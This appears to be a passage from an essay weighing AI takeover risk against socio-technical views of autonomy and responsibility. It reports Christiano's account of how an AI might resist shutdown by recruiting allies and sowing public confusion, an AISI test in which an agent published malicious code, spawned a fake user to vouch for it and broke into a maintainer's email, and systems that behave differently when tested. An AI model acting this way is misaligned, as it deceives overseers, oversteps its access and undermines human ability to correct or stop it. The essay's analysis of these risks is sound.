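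Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems are pursuing goals and people can no longer stop them. Even the American president would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He thought many people could well die, and that a takeover would end human self-determination even if they survived.

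He also described how a system might get past the people around it by recruiting human allies and setting people with conflicting goals against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government tried to shut the system down, the public might not be able to tell whether the AI was causing the trouble or the government was abusing its power.

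Something similar has already happened on a small scale. Field recounts a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude published malicious code to complete a task. When the software's maintainer got in its way, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code. It also broke into the maintainer's email. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who hosts the lectures, compared supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult.

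The three comparisons do little to ease these worries. A takeover, as Christiano defines it, requires systems with goals, but not free will. The fact that human minds are also opaque is no reassurance, since, as Hill points out, nothing hidden in a human official's mind would lead her to turn the universe into paper clips, whereas some researchers fear that an AI might do so while carrying out its instructions. A low error rate in tests means less if systems can recognise that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, as Christiano says they can.

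For a system this capable, the answer would no longer depend on the arrangement. Ashby and Corley could write whatever rules they liked, but nobody in either town could intervene, so the system's abilities and aims would determine the answer.

The arrangements people make would still affect whether anyone built such a system and what they connected it to. Christiano himself proposes such arrangements. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take at least several months. He was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view. It would also be harder for a system to sow confusion if governments and companies had agreed in advance who could order a shutdown and how they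 would tell the public.

But this reply works only while people can still change the arrangement, so the socio-technical argument depends on the people and safeguards around a system being able to contain it. Christiano's figures are personal judgements and may be much too high. Even so, if a town learned that its dam had a 10% chance of bursting within a year, it would work on making the dam safe before improving the complaints procedure for people living downstream.

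### Is "sociotechnical blindness" still a fair charge?

In 2017 Johnson and Verdicchio might have said that warnings like Christiano's suffer from "sociotechnical blindness" because they overlook the people who make AI systems what they are. They made this charge against Omohundro, who imagined a chess robot that breaks into computers and robs banks to get more resources for chess. They also made it against Roman Yampolskiy, who imagined that a machine told to make everyone happy might surgically fix smiles on their faces.

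Johnson and Verdicchio supported the charge with several claims about machines, including that behaviour like the chess robot's would require a radically different kind of computing. This claim no longer holds, because AI agents running on conventional computers have since broken into other people's computers, as in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

Their claim that a machine's goals always trace back to a human designer's choice needs qualifying. People choose what to reward in training, but Field reports the researchers' warning that training rewards models for getting a high score, not for helping people. A model may therefore acquire a goal that nobody chose, even though it resulted from people's choices. Tracing the goal back to those choices helps establish who is responsible, but it does not show that anyone is in control.

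Johnson and Verdicchio argue more convincingly about responsibility. The philosopher Andreas Matthias imagined a robot dog that learns to save battery power by galloping, then runs into a small child. Matthias thought nobody could justly be held responsible, because nobody could have foreseen the accident. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that designers who gave the robot the ability to gallop and the goal of saving power should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. The designers of a general-purpose agent can't list every hazard, but they still decide to release it.

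The charge of sociotechnical blindness is still fair against people who talk about AI as if it were arriving by itself. It hardly applies to Christiano, who discussed companies, governments and the public at length. Critics who look only at the people involved can make the opposite mistake of overlooking what the machines can now do.

### If all autonomy is relational

Another objection is that if autonomy always depends on relations, the term may no longer distinguish anything. Bächle, for example, ranks humanoid robots as the most autonomous artificial agents because they have many connections with their surroundings. But if more connections meant more autonomy, a courier whose app tracks, rates and directs him all day would be more autonomous than one who works for himself.

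This is a good objection to measuring autonomy by the number of relations, but relational words can still distinguish between things. "Debtor" describes a relation, and it is useful because it specifies which one matters and not everyone is in debt. "Autonomous" can be just as useful if people say what they mean by it. They can ask how much human intervention a machine needs while running, and whether a person can live by reasons and values of her own. By the second test, the tracked courier has less autonomy than his self-employed colleague, however many relations he has.

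The example of the councils doesn't depend on the word "autonomy". People could stop using it and still ask who in Ashby can restart the payments.

### What survives

The socio-technical argument holds for systems that people can reliably stop. General facts about humans and machines cannot settle who can intervene in such a system, contest its results, answer for the harm it does or leave it. A council with a reasonably accurate program should therefore put its effort into the officers, the letters and the appeals panel.

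Somebody first has to establish that people can stop the system. That requires evidence about what the machine can do, what it tends to pursue, and whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. For the benefits program, an engineer could probably find this out in an afternoon. For an AI agent with access to the council's computers, the developer may be the only one able to find out, and the council would have to decide whether to believe it.
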